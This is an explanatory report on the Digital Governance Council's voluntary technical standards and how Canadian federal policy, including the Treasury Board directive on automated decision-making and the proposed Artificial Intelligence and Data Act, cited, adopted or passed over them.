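# The Digital Governance Council's AI standards and Canadian federal AI policy

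## The council, and how a voluntary standard enters federal policy

The Digital Governance Council is a Canadian non-profit organization that brings together senior technology executives from government, business and the voluntary sector. Until January 2023 it was called the CIO Strategy Council, after the chief information officers who sat on it. The council writes voluntary technical standards. In 2019 it published an AI standard on automated decision systems, meaning technology that makes a decision about a person or case, or assists the human who makes it. It published a second edition in 2021. In 2025 its standards institute reissued the standard, under the same number, as a standard on AI in small and medium organizations.

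During the same years, the federal government wrote its own AI rules. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for the administration of federal departments, has required those departments to follow a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department, was responsible for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government introduced in June 2022 and Parliament never passed. A companion document of March 2023 explained how the government would put the act into effect, and a voluntary code on advanced generative AI followed that September. The bill, the code and the later versions of the directive could all have cited a Canadian standard on a closely related subject. The council's origins and the way a voluntary standard acquires force help explain why they might or might not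 have done so.

### Founders, accreditation and a new name

The council dates from 2017, according to Research Money's *Digital advocacy non-profits join forces to address barriers to scaling*, and the idea came from inside the federal government. In the Ottawa Business Journal's *KNBIA's Jenna Sudds spearheads new national CIO Strategy Council*, Jenna Sudds, the council's first executive director, called Alex Benay the project's "visionary". Benay was then the Government of Canada's chief information officer. He became co-chair alongside Jim Balsillie, a co-founder of BlackBerry and later a critic of AIDA. Sudds argued for the council on the grounds that many other countries had such a body and Canada did not. It started with roughly 20 members from governments and from industries such as banking, oil and gas, and food manufacturing. Their priorities included AI, cyber security and data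 privacy. The council also planned to advise on procurement policy and to write Canadian technology standards where none existed.

Benay's post gave the council a close tie to the Treasury Board Secretariat, where the federal chief information officer works, but no authority over departments. The tie weakened early, as Benay had left for MindBridge Ai by October 2019, though he remained co-chair. In an interview for Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* (2019), he said he ultimately wanted governments, banks and other organizations to refuse any technology that did not comply with the AI standard. He described the council's planned standards on personal data and digital identity as a "first step toward regulation".

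To write standards with national standing, the council needed accreditation from the Standards Council of Canada. The two names are easy to confuse. The Standards Council of Canada is a federal Crown corporation, and it accredits both the bodies that write standards and the firms that certify compliance with them. It accredited the CIO Strategy Council in April 2019. In its annual report the Standards Council of Canada (2019) told readers that the newcomer could now develop National Standards of Canada on the ethical use of data and AI. The group it joined was small: the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2020) counted ten accredited standards bodies, and the council was the only one to work exclusively on technology. Accreditation also entailed acceptance of the World Trade Organization's code of good practice for standards bodies, as IT World Canada noted in *Can standards help a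 CIO address AI/ML risks?*

Balsillie and the chief executive, Keith Jansa, announced the new name on 30 January 2023. In the Digital Governance Council's *Canada's Digital Governance Organization Strengthens Trust in Digital Economy* (2023), Jansa attributed the change to members who saw a pressing need to govern how organizations use data and emerging technologies. The wider mandate covered a forum for executives, trials of new technology, standards, and the certification of organizations against digital governance standards. Standards work went to a new division, the Digital Governance Standards Institute, which the council described as independent. The institute's chair, Vanessa Vermette, was a vice-president at the Canada School of Public Service, so a federal official still held a senior position. The Standards Council of Canada's *Requirements & Guidance* (2019) already required a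 standards body with corporate links to a certifier to keep the management of the two activities clearly separate.

### How a committee approves a standard

A National Standard of Canada is a standard that an accredited body has written following the Standards Council of Canada's rules, which are mostly about procedure. The body must identify a need among stakeholders, who may be legislators, governments, companies or consumers, so a national standard can be developed without a government asking for it. The body must also publish a notice of intent, avoid duplicating other standards, and build on international standards where suitable ones exist. The committee developing the standard has to balance producers, users, regulators and general interests so that no category dominates the vote. The public gets at least 60 days to comment on the draft, or at least 45 if the matter is urgent for safety,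 health or environmental reasons. After the committee's final vote, someone outside the committee checks that it followed the procedure.

At the Digital Governance Standards Institute, any stakeholder may propose a standard. A Standards Policy Committee decides whether to take up the proposal and gives the work to a technical committee, which anyone with an interest can join without a fee and which has no maximum size. A draft passes when three numerical conditions hold together, and when the committee has also dealt with the public comments and answered each negative vote. In a committee of 60 participants where 44 cast a vote, two fairly similar results come out differently:

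| Condition | 34 for, 10 against | 32 for, 12 against |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all participants in favour | 56.7%: met | 53.3%: met |
| At least two-thirds of votes cast in favour | 77.3%: met | 72.7%: met |
| No more than a quarter of votes cast against | 22.7%: met | 27.3%: not met |

The institute added the quarter limit itself. The Standards Council of Canada requires only the majority and the two-thirds share, so 32 to 12 would satisfy its minimum. Under its rules, however, a negative vote without a stated reason counts as not cast. If two of the 12 objectors gave no reasons, the result would become 32 to 10, the negative share would drop to 23.8 per cent, and the draft would pass.

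The limit matters more in a small ballot. Lexpert's *New standard on digital trust, identity, credentials, wallets approved* describes one balloting group at the institute: five producers, five members from government or regulators, three users and three people representing the general interest. If all 16 voted, the five government members could stop a draft by voting together against it, since five is more than a quarter of 16. That 11 to 5 result would still meet the national minimum.

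### From voluntary standard to obligation

A National Standard of Canada is not binding on its own. The Standards Council of Canada advises standards writers to leave certification and regulatory requirements out of a standard's own requirements and include them only as background information. Any obligation to follow the standard has to come from outside the document, and in federal policy it can arise in four ways.

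Citation in guidance is the least binding way for a voluntary standard to enter federal policy. A department recommends the standard or mentions it as an example, and readers remain free to do something else. A certification program goes further. Its owner chooses a standard, auditors check applicants against it, and those who pass may display a mark. Companies can stay out, but those that want the mark must meet that standard. In procurement, the buyer writes the standard into a contract, which makes it compulsory in practice for a supplier who needs the work.

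The strongest route is incorporation by reference, in which a legislature or regulator names the standard in a law or regulation and compliance becomes a legal duty. A regulator can also write its own requirement and issue guidance that identifies some ways to meet it. Before withdrawing a standard, standards bodies must consider the effect on any Canadian legislation that refers to it.

The institute also lists other ways that standards become mandatory. Some council members commit to a standard to lead by example, and some markets have settled on one design, as with the QWERTY keyboard. The institute also warns that an organization could be sued for failing to meet a relevant voluntary standard. These pressures can work without any federal decision, so they are weak evidence about federal policy.

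When the federal government writes an instrument on a subject that a standard already covers, it can cite the standard, adopt it or pass it over. It cites the standard by naming it as guidance, and adopts it by making it the basis of a rule or program, whether through certification, contract terms or regulation. It passes the standard over when it could have used it but does not name it. This is not necessarily a rejection, since officials may already have rules of their own or may not have considered the standard.

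### Cited: the identity standard

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guideline on Service and Digital* advises departments on carrying out a binding Treasury Board policy. In section 4.6.3, on cyber security, the Secretariat suggests that departments use digital identity services that support approved trust frameworks and standards, and it cites the council's standard on digital trust and identity, CAN/CIOSC 103-1:2020, as an example. A trust framework is a set of agreed rules that lets one organization accept an identity that another has verified.

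The binding policy requires deputy heads, the top officials in each department, to use approved trust frameworks. The council's standard appears only in the advice, after the words "such as". Choosing a different standard would not in itself breach the policy.

Governments had supplied some of the standard's content. Public officials had been working since late 2014 on a public sector version of the Pan-Canadian Trust Framework, and they reported regularly to intergovernmental councils. According to the PSP PCTF Working Group's *PCTF Working Group Close Out Presentation* (2020), version 1.1 of that work went into CAN/CIOSC 103-1. The federal digital identity vision was presented to the council in November 2017, the council's first year, according to a timeline in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Digital Identity Update* (2019). The working group's 2020 presentation does not identify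 anyone who asked for the standard, so the evidence points to shared text and early contact but does not establish that the federal government commissioned it.

The Secretariat also still cites the 2020 edition, which is out of date. The institute's catalogue entry for *CAN/DGSI 103-1* (2023) lists a second edition issued in 2023, reaffirmed in 2024 and revised in 2026. The latest revision aligns its terminology with a companion code of practice and clarifies the duty to tell credential holders when an identity system changes, according to the Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Publication of CAN/DGSI 103-1*. The Secretariat gives a general warning that it is reviewing the policies behind the guideline and that some references may not match the latest instruments.

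Section 4.5 of the same guideline covers automated decision-making. In the version with a note on the December 2025 accessibility regulations, the section refers departments to the directive and its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels, but does not mention the AI standard.

### Adopted: the cyber security standard

The federal government had a use for CAN/CIOSC 104, the standard on baseline cyber security for small and medium organizations, before the council had written it. The Government of Canada's *CyberSecure certification to help protect businesses from cyber attacks* (2020) recounts that a federal review had called on the government to back a cyber security standard, and that Budget 2018 announced a certification program. ISED launched the program, CyberSecure Canada, as a pilot on 12 August 2019, using baseline controls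 from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment. According to the law firm Langlois, in *Canadian Government Launches Cybersecurity Certification Program*, the pilot would last until a National Standard of Canada based on those controls was in place.

In December 2019 the Standards Council of Canada engaged the CIO Strategy Council to write a standard for the program, according to Electrical Industry's *New Standard in Development to Protect Canadian SMEs Against Cyberattacks* (2019). The Standards Council was working with ISED and the Communications Security Establishment under the 2018 National Cyber Security Strategy. As with digital identity, the CIO Strategy Council's committee could build on text that public officials had already produced.

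In March 2022 the CIO Strategy Council and CyberCatch (2022), a company that is a member of the council, announced a software service to help organizations comply with the standard.

The program uses a conventional certification process. Applicants first put 13 security controls in place, including an incident response plan, automatic patching and secure device configuration, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *CyberSecure Canada information sheet*. An accredited certification body then audits them. To keep the auditors impartial, the Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for the Accreditation of CyberSecure Canada Certification Bodies* (2020) bars staff who have advised a customer from helping to certify it for at least two years.

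The Standards Council of Canada's *Scope of Accreditation* (2023) for one certifier, Cyber Security Canada, gives the date of adoption. The firm's auditors were to use the Cyber Centre's controls until 31 December 2022 and CAN/CIOSC 104:2021 from 1 January 2023. From then on, an organization that wanted the CyberSecure Canada mark had to meet the Digital Governance Council's standard, but seeking the mark was voluntary.

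Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) gave up its role as program authority three months later, on 31 March 2023, according to its *CyberSecure Canada* page, which refers organizations to the Standards Council of Canada for certification and recertification. The Standards Council, the Crown corporation that commissioned the standard, has thus been the federal body responsible for the program since then. The institute has since divided the standard into two levels, the first for smaller organizations just starting on cyber security, according to the law firm Osler. The Standards Council was slow to change the edition in use, and in May 2025 its *Portée d'accréditation* (2025) for the same certifier still listed CAN/CIOSC 104:2021.

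Adoption in one program also did not carry over to the next. The government built a separate scheme for defence suppliers on a different document, the Canadian industrial security standard ITSP.10.171 (Government of Canada, *Program Overview*). This scheme works through procurement, and the Government of Canada's *Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification* (2026) scheduled the first requirements for select defence contracts from summer 2026, with assessments by accredited third parties to follow at the higher levels.

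## 2019 to 2026: the automated decision standard and the Treasury Board directive

The federal government's directive on automated decisions came before the council's standard on them. Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board, launched the directive on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). It took effect that April, and departments had a year to comply. The council published the first edition of its standard in October 2019. The second edition followed on 1 October 2021, according to the AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue. The original directive therefore could not have cited the standard, but every later version could have.

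Benay thought government could apply the standard through procurement, by refusing to buy technology that did not meet it. He told Global Government Forum that many companies were selling algorithms no one could explain, and that buyers who followed the standard would avoid these, as well as systems that made decisions without their users' knowledge.

By then the federal government had its own way of screening suppliers. When it launched the directive, it announced a list of prequalified AI companies, which it had assessed partly on their ability to use AI responsibly. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by three Secretariat officials, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, later described the list as more than 100 vendors capable of meeting the directive's requirements. The officials used the directive as the benchmark for a suitable supplier, whereas Benay had wanted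 to use the standard.

### How the directive works

Whether the directive covers a system depends on five tests, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains in its version of June 2025:

- A department must be using the system. The directive reaches about 97 federal institutions.
- The department must have developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or significantly modified it since.
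- The system must play some part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It must replace or assist human judgment.
- It must be in production, which includes a pilot that affects real clients.

The directive can apply to systems using any technique, including rules-based systems and neural networks, even when an officer makes the final decision. It does not cover a program that only checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, or one that applies an age limit set in regulations. Some institutions are also exempt, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which administers benefits as well as taxes and is excluded because of its own statute.

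Before a system goes into production, the responsible official, normally an assistant deputy minister, must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current questionnaire has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page of May 2026. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, including 55 for data, 52 for impact, and at most 8 for the type of decision. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points.

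A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, which takes 62 points, can deduct 15 per cent from its raw risk score. Otherwise, it keeps the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

The deduction can lower a project's level. A raw score of 95 is 56 per cent of 169, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the same project drops to 80.75, or 48 per cent, which is Level II. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious on mitigation questions, because the department earns no credit, but on risk questions a department that knows little about its system can end up with a lower risk score.

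Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before production, and publish the final results on the government's Open Government Portal. The level then determines several duties. Appendix C of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version of April 2023, sets them out as follows:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
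|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice, plus published documentation on the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation of a refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
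| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The expert reviewers may come from government, a university, a non-governmental organization or a contractor. The department must publish their review, or a summary of it, before the system goes into production. Under the 2023 version, a department could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. From Level II upward, departments also had to complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how a project affects different groups of people.

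At all four levels, every department must offer clients any available options for challenging the decision. Departments must also test for bias before launch, monitor afterwards and get legal advice early.

The Treasury Board can respond to non-compliance with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. Bitar and colleagues describe measures ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. When they wrote, during the third review of 2022–23, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive. Departments had published only five assessments, some of them after the system was already in use. The officials attributed the low number partly to the April 2020 start date and the pandemic, and conceded that many institutions might not have known about the directive.

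### What the AI standard requires

More than 100 experts contributed to the first edition over the course of a year. The standard sets minimum requirements for buying, deploying and using automated decision systems, and the council offered it free to companies, governments and non-profits. According to Global Government Forum, the requirements cover risk management, impact evaluation, appeal and escalation, planning, and the deployment, maintenance and monitoring of systems. They build on ethical principles such as those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which call for transparency, continual risk assessment and a way for people to challenge outcomes.

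The council's main claim for the standard was that an organization's conformity to it could be measured and tested, which is not true of a list of principles. In IT World Canada's *Canada's CIO Strategy Council publishes national AI standards*, Jansa said that principles of openness and transparency existed internationally, but that no one had defined how to achieve them. He presented the standard as a benchmark for an organization's internal management process. Companies may well have lacked such a benchmark, but federal departments already had a detailed process in the directive.

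The 2021 edition applies only to AI that uses machine learning for automated decisions. Its requirements are principles-based, and an organization's practices may depend on its size, ownership, operations, strategy and risk profile, according to the AI Standards Hub. Two organizations with the same software could therefore follow the standard in different ways, whereas the directive gives departments with the same score the same level-based duties, even if the departments are very different.

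### The two instruments compared

| | Directive, April 2023 version | AI standard, 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Federal departments | Any organization that commits to it or accepts it in a contract |
| What triggers a duty | A system makes or assists an administrative decision | A committed organization uses machine learning for automated decisions |
| Publication | Impact assessment, and peer review findings from Level II | Transparency and responsible disclosure, following the OECD principles |
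| Outside review | At least one expert from Level II, or a journal publication | Possible, since conformity is testable, but left to the organization or its customers |
| Enforcement | Measures under the Financial Administration Act | Only what a contract or certification program provides |

The directive is the stronger instrument where it applies, because it has the Treasury Board's authority and makes assessments public. But more organizations can adopt the standard, including banks, provinces and software suppliers, which the directive does not bind.

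Departments could have used the standard and the directive together in federal purchasing. When a department uses proprietary software, the 2023 directive requires it to secure the government's right to test the system and to let outside parties audit it. An auditor or a contractor acting as peer reviewer could assess the system against the AI standard. The directive does not prescribe a method, so a department could use the standard without any change to the rules.

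### A benefit application under both

Suppose a department buys a machine-learning system that reads benefit applications and recommends approval or refusal to an officer. The Secretariat's scope guide includes a nearly identical case as an example of a system the directive covers. Suppose the system has a raw score of 95 and 55 mitigation points. The deduction requires 62 points, so the project stays at Level III.

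The department must then publish its assessment, have at least one expert review the system, and obtain the deputy head's approval. It must also tell applicants that an automated system contributes to the decision and publish documentation on how the system works. An officer must make the final decision, and the department must give anyone refused a benefit an individual explanation. Seven more mitigation points would bring the project down to Level II, where the directive doesn't require the deputy head's approval or a human decision.

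If the department had followed only the AI standard, it would have evaluated the system's impact, managed its risks, arranged for appeals and planned its monitoring. Much of that work would help it answer the federal questionnaire but could not replace the questionnaire, because the directive requires the Secretariat's own assessment. The department would still have to calculate the impact level, publish the results on the federal portal, complete the Gender-based Analysis Plus and get the deputy head's approval.

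A department that had followed only the directive would have less left to do, but it could not yet claim to meet the standard. The directive applies to one system at a time, while the standard also covers how the organization running the system manages it. The department would have to show that its procedures for risk, compliance and escalation met the standard's requirements. Appeals are a likely gap, because the 2023 directive requires departments to offer clients the recourse options that are "available" but not to create new ones. The standard requires an organization to plan for appeals and escalation.

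If the department in the example replaced machine learning with fixed rules that still assisted an officer's judgment, the directive would apply but the 2021 edition of the standard would not. If the Canada Revenue Agency ran the original system, the directive would not apply, though the agency could still choose to follow the standard.

Real systems can score much lower than the invented one. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that manages the workload of benefit claims give it a raw score of 30 and place it at Level I, under an earlier version of the questionnaire. The department therefore did not have to arrange a peer review, give advance notice or complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus. The standard might have added the most in a case like this, because its minimum requirements include impact evaluation and appeals.

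### The search for the standard in federal documents

The directive's first review was the first opportunity to cite the standard. The resulting version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), was published in March 2021, nearly a year and a half after the standard, but does not name it in its text or reference list. The second review, in 2021–22, produced guidance but did not change the directive's text. The April 2023 version does not name the standard either. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) describes seven changes in that version, including extending the directive to internal services such as hiring and strengthening the rules on bias testing and explanation. None of the seven concerns outside standards.

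The directive does not mention the standard, but this is weak evidence that officials deliberately left it out. The directive's reference lists contain only federal statutes and Treasury Board instruments. There were five of each in 2021, and six statutes and seven instruments in 2023. An outside standard would have been out of place in these lists, whatever officials thought of it.

The review papers are better evidence, because their authors were looking for ideas elsewhere. Bitar and colleagues drew their proposed criteria for explaining decisions from a 2016 French law. They also discussed New York City's rules on automated hiring and a framework from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, and cited Australia's AI ethics principles. Their report doesn't mention the AI standard in its text or references, although the standard was by then in its second edition and covered the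 same kind of system. The report reflects the position of the Secretariat's data and AI policy team, which oversaw the directive, rather than an official government view.

The fourth review began in the summer of 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's two main papers for the review, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) and the line-by-line *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), do not name the AI standard. Officials proposed that departments notify clients even at Level I, get an assistant deputy minister's approval for every Level I and II system, and send the Secretariat a compliance summary before production. They also proposed dropping journal publication as an alternative to peer review, because a journal's reviewers were unlikely to assess a system as broadly as the directive intended.

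The overview does, however, name a different technical standard. Officials proposed adding a question to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment on whether the system complies with CAN/ASC EN 301 549:2024, which covers the accessibility of information technology, so they were evidently willing to write a national standard into the questionnaire. A similar question about the AI standard would have fitted the same format, and if it had counted as mitigation, compliance could have helped a project reach the 80 per cent mark. The two standards are not equivalent candidates, though, because the accessibility standard comes from a federal body, Accessibility Standards Canada, and the government already had legal duties on accessibility.

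The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to publish the amended directive in late spring 2025, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page. *Policy Summer Reading List*, an undated summer note from the advertising trade association IAB Canada, reports that the update had come out that week. The final text differs from the proposals. In November 2024 officials had put Gender-based Analysis Plus in subsection 6.3.7 and legal consultation in 6.3.10, but the May 2026 assessment page refers to them as 6.3.8 and 6.3.12. The proposals therefore show what officials intended before consultation, and are only indirect evidence of the wording the Treasury Board adopted.

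Later guidance is consistent with the proposals. Neither the scope guide of June 2025 nor the assessment page of May 2026 names the AI standard. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026), published in January, tells departments to read the directive and the federal guide on generative AI before they adopt the technology. Its reference list includes a federal list of AI suppliers, but neither that list nor the guide's text names the standard. Section 4.5 of the Guideline on Service and Digital does not name it either.

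The Secretariat passed over the AI standard in all of these documents, but not because it avoided outside work. Its guide to peer review builds on research by Kelly Bronson, Jason Millar and their team at the University of Ottawa, according to the university. The directive also made the Chief Information Officer of Canada responsible for developing common approaches with partners in other sectors, so the office's mandate allowed it to cooperate with the council.

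The documents give no reason for the omission, but the most likely one is that the Secretariat did not need the standard. It already had a binding directive, its own questionnaire and a team to maintain both, and departments would have gained little from a second, voluntary process for the same systems. The council's identity standard was more useful to officials because departments needed trust frameworks that other organizations would also accept. The AI standard depended on the directive, which its 2025 edition names.

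### Heisler on standards against bias

An ethics standard may also have seemed a poor fit because the directive originated in administrative law. In *Standards for the control of algorithmic bias in the Canadian administrative context*, Heisler (2022) asks which standards should apply to machine learning in government decisions in order to reduce disparate impact, in which a system's results fall more heavily on a protected group. Heisler acknowledges the work of standards bodies but argues that the rationale for such standards must come from the law.

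Heisler derived a framework from the principles of administrative law and from *Fraser v. Canada (Attorney General)*, a Supreme Court of Canada decision on substantive equality. The framework's three parts are standards for preventing biased predictions, evaluating predictions, and measuring disparities between groups. The thesis recommends ways to implement these standards through the directive.

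On this view, citing the AI standard would not have been enough, because it starts from ethical principles. But the directive also has a weakness, because the April 2023 version requires departments to test data and models for unintended bias without specifying a measure of bias or an acceptable limit. One department could compare refusal rates across groups of benefit applicants while another compared only error rates, and both could comply. Equality law can justify a test, but someone still has to turn it into a calculation that a department can run, and technical committees are well suited to that work.

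## 2022 to January 2025: standards in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The directive binds federal departments, while AIDA was the government's attempt to regulate AI in the private sector. AIDA left most of the detail to later regulations, so a technical standard could have played a larger role under it than under the directive, for which officials already had their own questionnaire.

AIDA was Part 3 of Bill C-27, which also contained a new consumer privacy act. AIDA's main rules applied to AI systems in international or interprovincial trade, and federal institutions were exempt.

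### Duties first, details later

As introduced, AIDA would have required anyone who designed, developed, made available or managed a "high-impact system" in the course of trade to take measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output. They would also have had to monitor whether those measures worked, and notify the minister if a system caused material harm or was likely to. Harm meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss to an individual. Biased output meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. A company that broke these rules could have been fined up to $10 million or 3 per cent of its gross global revenues, whichever was greater.

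The bill left it to regulations to define which systems were high-impact and what measures would be enough. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) called the result "a box of morphable puzzle pieces" with no picture to work from.

François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, sent the House of Commons industry committee a long set of amendments on 28 November 2023. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) said in an accompanying guide that parliamentarians and stakeholders had asked above all for clarity. The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact use: employment, access to services, biometrics, online content moderation, health care and emergency services, courts and administrative bodies, and policing. They gave developers and operators separate duties, added rules for general-purpose systems, and required companies to keep a written accountability framework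 suited to their size and risks. Much of the detail still depended on regulations.

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and its customers are a bank and a federal department. Under the amendments, the program would be high-impact because it affects hiring. Before releasing it, the company would have to assess its possible adverse impacts, mitigate the risks, test the mitigation measures, build in features for human oversight and write an operating manual. The bank would have to assign people to oversee the program and publish a description of how the bank used it. If the program caused serious harm, the bank would have to stop using it until better safeguards were in place. The department would be outside AIDA but subject to the directive. If AIDA and the directive had recognized the same standard, the company could have done much of this work once for both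 customers.

### Where a standard could have entered the act

The preamble to Bill C-27, as quoted by Sookman, states that AI systems that cross provincial and international borders "should be consistent with national and international standards". A preamble can guide a court's interpretation but creates no duties. The passage doesn't name a particular standard, but "national" standards could have included a National Standard of Canada.

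AIDA's operative clauses contain no reference to technical standards and no express power to incorporate one by reference. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) merges AIDA's original wording with the November amendments. Both provisions are absent from its text of 12 December 2023 and from the official motions.

The government probably did not need an express power. The Statutory Instruments Act gives federal regulation-makers a general power to incorporate outside documents, so cabinet could have named the AI standard in a regulation. AIDA had other openings too:

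| Provision | Subject | Possible use of a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Section 36 | Cabinet regulations, including on risk measures | Make a standard compulsory |
| Section 32(c) | Ministerial guidelines on compliance | Recommend a standard |
| Section 15(2) | Qualifications of auditors | Require competence in auditing against a standard |
| Section 7(1)(i), proposed in November 2023 | Outside assessment of a general-purpose system before release | Supply criteria for the assessor |
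| Section 30(4) | Due diligence as a defence to an offence | Help a company show that it took care |

A legislature can also provide that a company that meets a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The company can still choose another method, but then has to show that it works. The EU AI Act does this for certain European standards. AIDA had no equivalent, and cabinet's power to create one by regulation was less clear than its power to incorporate a standard.

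Such a presumption would have answered part of Sookman's complaint that AIDA combined vague duties with severe penalties. A small company could have worked through a published list of requirements instead of guessing what a regulator would accept. However, a standards committee would have helped decide what the law required in practice. The balanced voting rules for national standards reduce the risk that industry dominates such a committee, but its members are not accountable to Parliament.

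### What the government promised in the companion document

In March 2023, ISED published *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* to reassure Canadians worried about AI and companies worried about inflexible rules. In it, officials promised to base the required measures on "international standards and best practices" to avoid undue effects on innovation.

The AI standard was then more than three years old, but officials wrote about standards mostly as something still to come. They expected "industry standards developed over the coming years" to support the act. They thought it important "for standards to emerge" so that businesses and the public would know what to expect, and warned that without clear standards companies would struggle to show that they used AI responsibly. Jansa had made much the same case for the AI standard in 2019.

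The government also said voluntary certifications could "play an important role" while the market adapted. It intended to concentrate on education and voluntary compliance in the first years, and would not expect small firms to have the same governance structures as large ones. The AI standard suited this approach fairly well because it was voluntary and testable, and organizations could adapt their practices to their size.

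The government planned to choose the standards after the bill passed. It listed "the types of standards and certifications that should be considered" among the subjects for consultation after royal assent. It planned six months of consultation on the regulations, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft and three months to bring the rules into force. The act would therefore take effect at least two years after it passed, and no sooner than 2025.

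Officials said they had designed AIDA's risk-based approach to align with the draft EU AI Act, the OECD's AI principles, and the Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also mentioned Canadian guidance, including Health Canada's principles for medical devices that use machine learning.

The companion document does not name the council or its AI standard in the copy that AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, collected in September 2024. AGORA warns that its copies may omit footnotes. The copy does not name any numbered technical standard, Canadian or foreign, so officials did not single out the council's for omission. But it does mention the NIST framework, which is also voluntary guidance for organizations managing AI risks, and officials could easily have mentioned a Canadian standard beside it.

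ISED's November 2023 guide and the attached motions also do not name the AI standard. The guide does name the directive, to explain why AIDA did not need to cover federal institutions, and it refers repeatedly to the EU and the OECD.

### Why officials may have left it out

Neither document gives a reason. ISED had probably heard of the council, since its own CyberSecure Canada program had adopted the council's cyber security standard shortly before the companion document came out. But the officials working on AIDA may have belonged to a different team.

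The best-documented explanation is that the government had postponed the decision. It had said publicly that it would choose standards after the bill passed, and naming one in the bill could have prejudged the consultation. This accounts well for the lack of any standard in the operative clauses, but less well for the AI standard's absence from the companion document. Officials could have mentioned it there as an example without committing to it, as they did with the foreign frameworks.

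The wish for rules that work across borders helps explain that difference. Officials wanted Canadian firms to have access to foreign markets, and ISED's guide reports that businesses had complained about the cost of dealing with different definitions and standards in each country. A company that sells in Canada and Europe gains little from a certificate that only Canadian customers recognize. In January 2023, Sookman pointed to the NIST framework and the draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. He listed American, European and international standards bodies, but no Canadian ones.

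The preference for international standards is documented, but the claim that it counted against the AI standard is an inference. That preference did not necessarily conflict with the AI standard, since the standard and AIDA both drew on the OECD's principles.

The AI standard was also narrower than the bill because it covered only decisions made using machine learning. AIDA's original definition included systems that used machine learning "or another technique" to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The November amendments broadened the bill further by dropping the list of techniques and adding duties for general-purpose systems, such as making AI-generated images and text identifiable. The AI standard plausibly suited software that ranks job applicants, but it was a poor fit for image generators.

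This mismatch is clear from the texts, but nothing shows that officials considered it. Cabinet could still have used the standard for some systems, because a proposed section 37.1 would have allowed different regulations for different categories of AI. For example, it could have applied the standard to hiring decisions and other rules to content moderation.

The government could also work on standards through the Standards Council of Canada, whose AI and Data Governance Standardization Collaborative published a white paper in January 2023, two months before the companion document. Some of the federal money for the national AI strategy also went towards developing and adopting AI standards. ISED may have preferred to wait for this wider work before backing any one document, although no official says so in the companion document or the guide. The Collaborative could have put forward the Digital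 Governance Council's AI standard among other documents, so it was not an obvious competitor to that council.

The deferral explains why the government had not adopted any standard. Its international focus is the most likely reason it cited foreign frameworks and not the Canadian standard. The narrow scope and the Collaborative's work probably made it easier to omit the Canadian standard, but the evidence for their influence is circumstantial.

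### Standards before the committee

The Collaborative's co-chair, Ashley Casovan, was among the witnesses who told the industry committee that standards mattered. She had led the first version of the directive at the Treasury Board Secretariat and by then worked for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. She argued that standards could keep a law relevant as technology changed and were "already reflected in AIDA", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #102 for Industry, Science and Technology*. They are reflected in the preamble and the government's stated plans, but not in the operative clauses. Casovan also spoke of "future agreed-upon standards", which suggests that she did not regard the choice as settled.

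Later in the meeting, she compared self-regulation to letting students write and mark their own tests. According to the record of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, she called for civil society, industry, government and academics to write the standards together and then use them to assess companies. The council's open technical committees follow a similar model, although she did not mention them in that answer.

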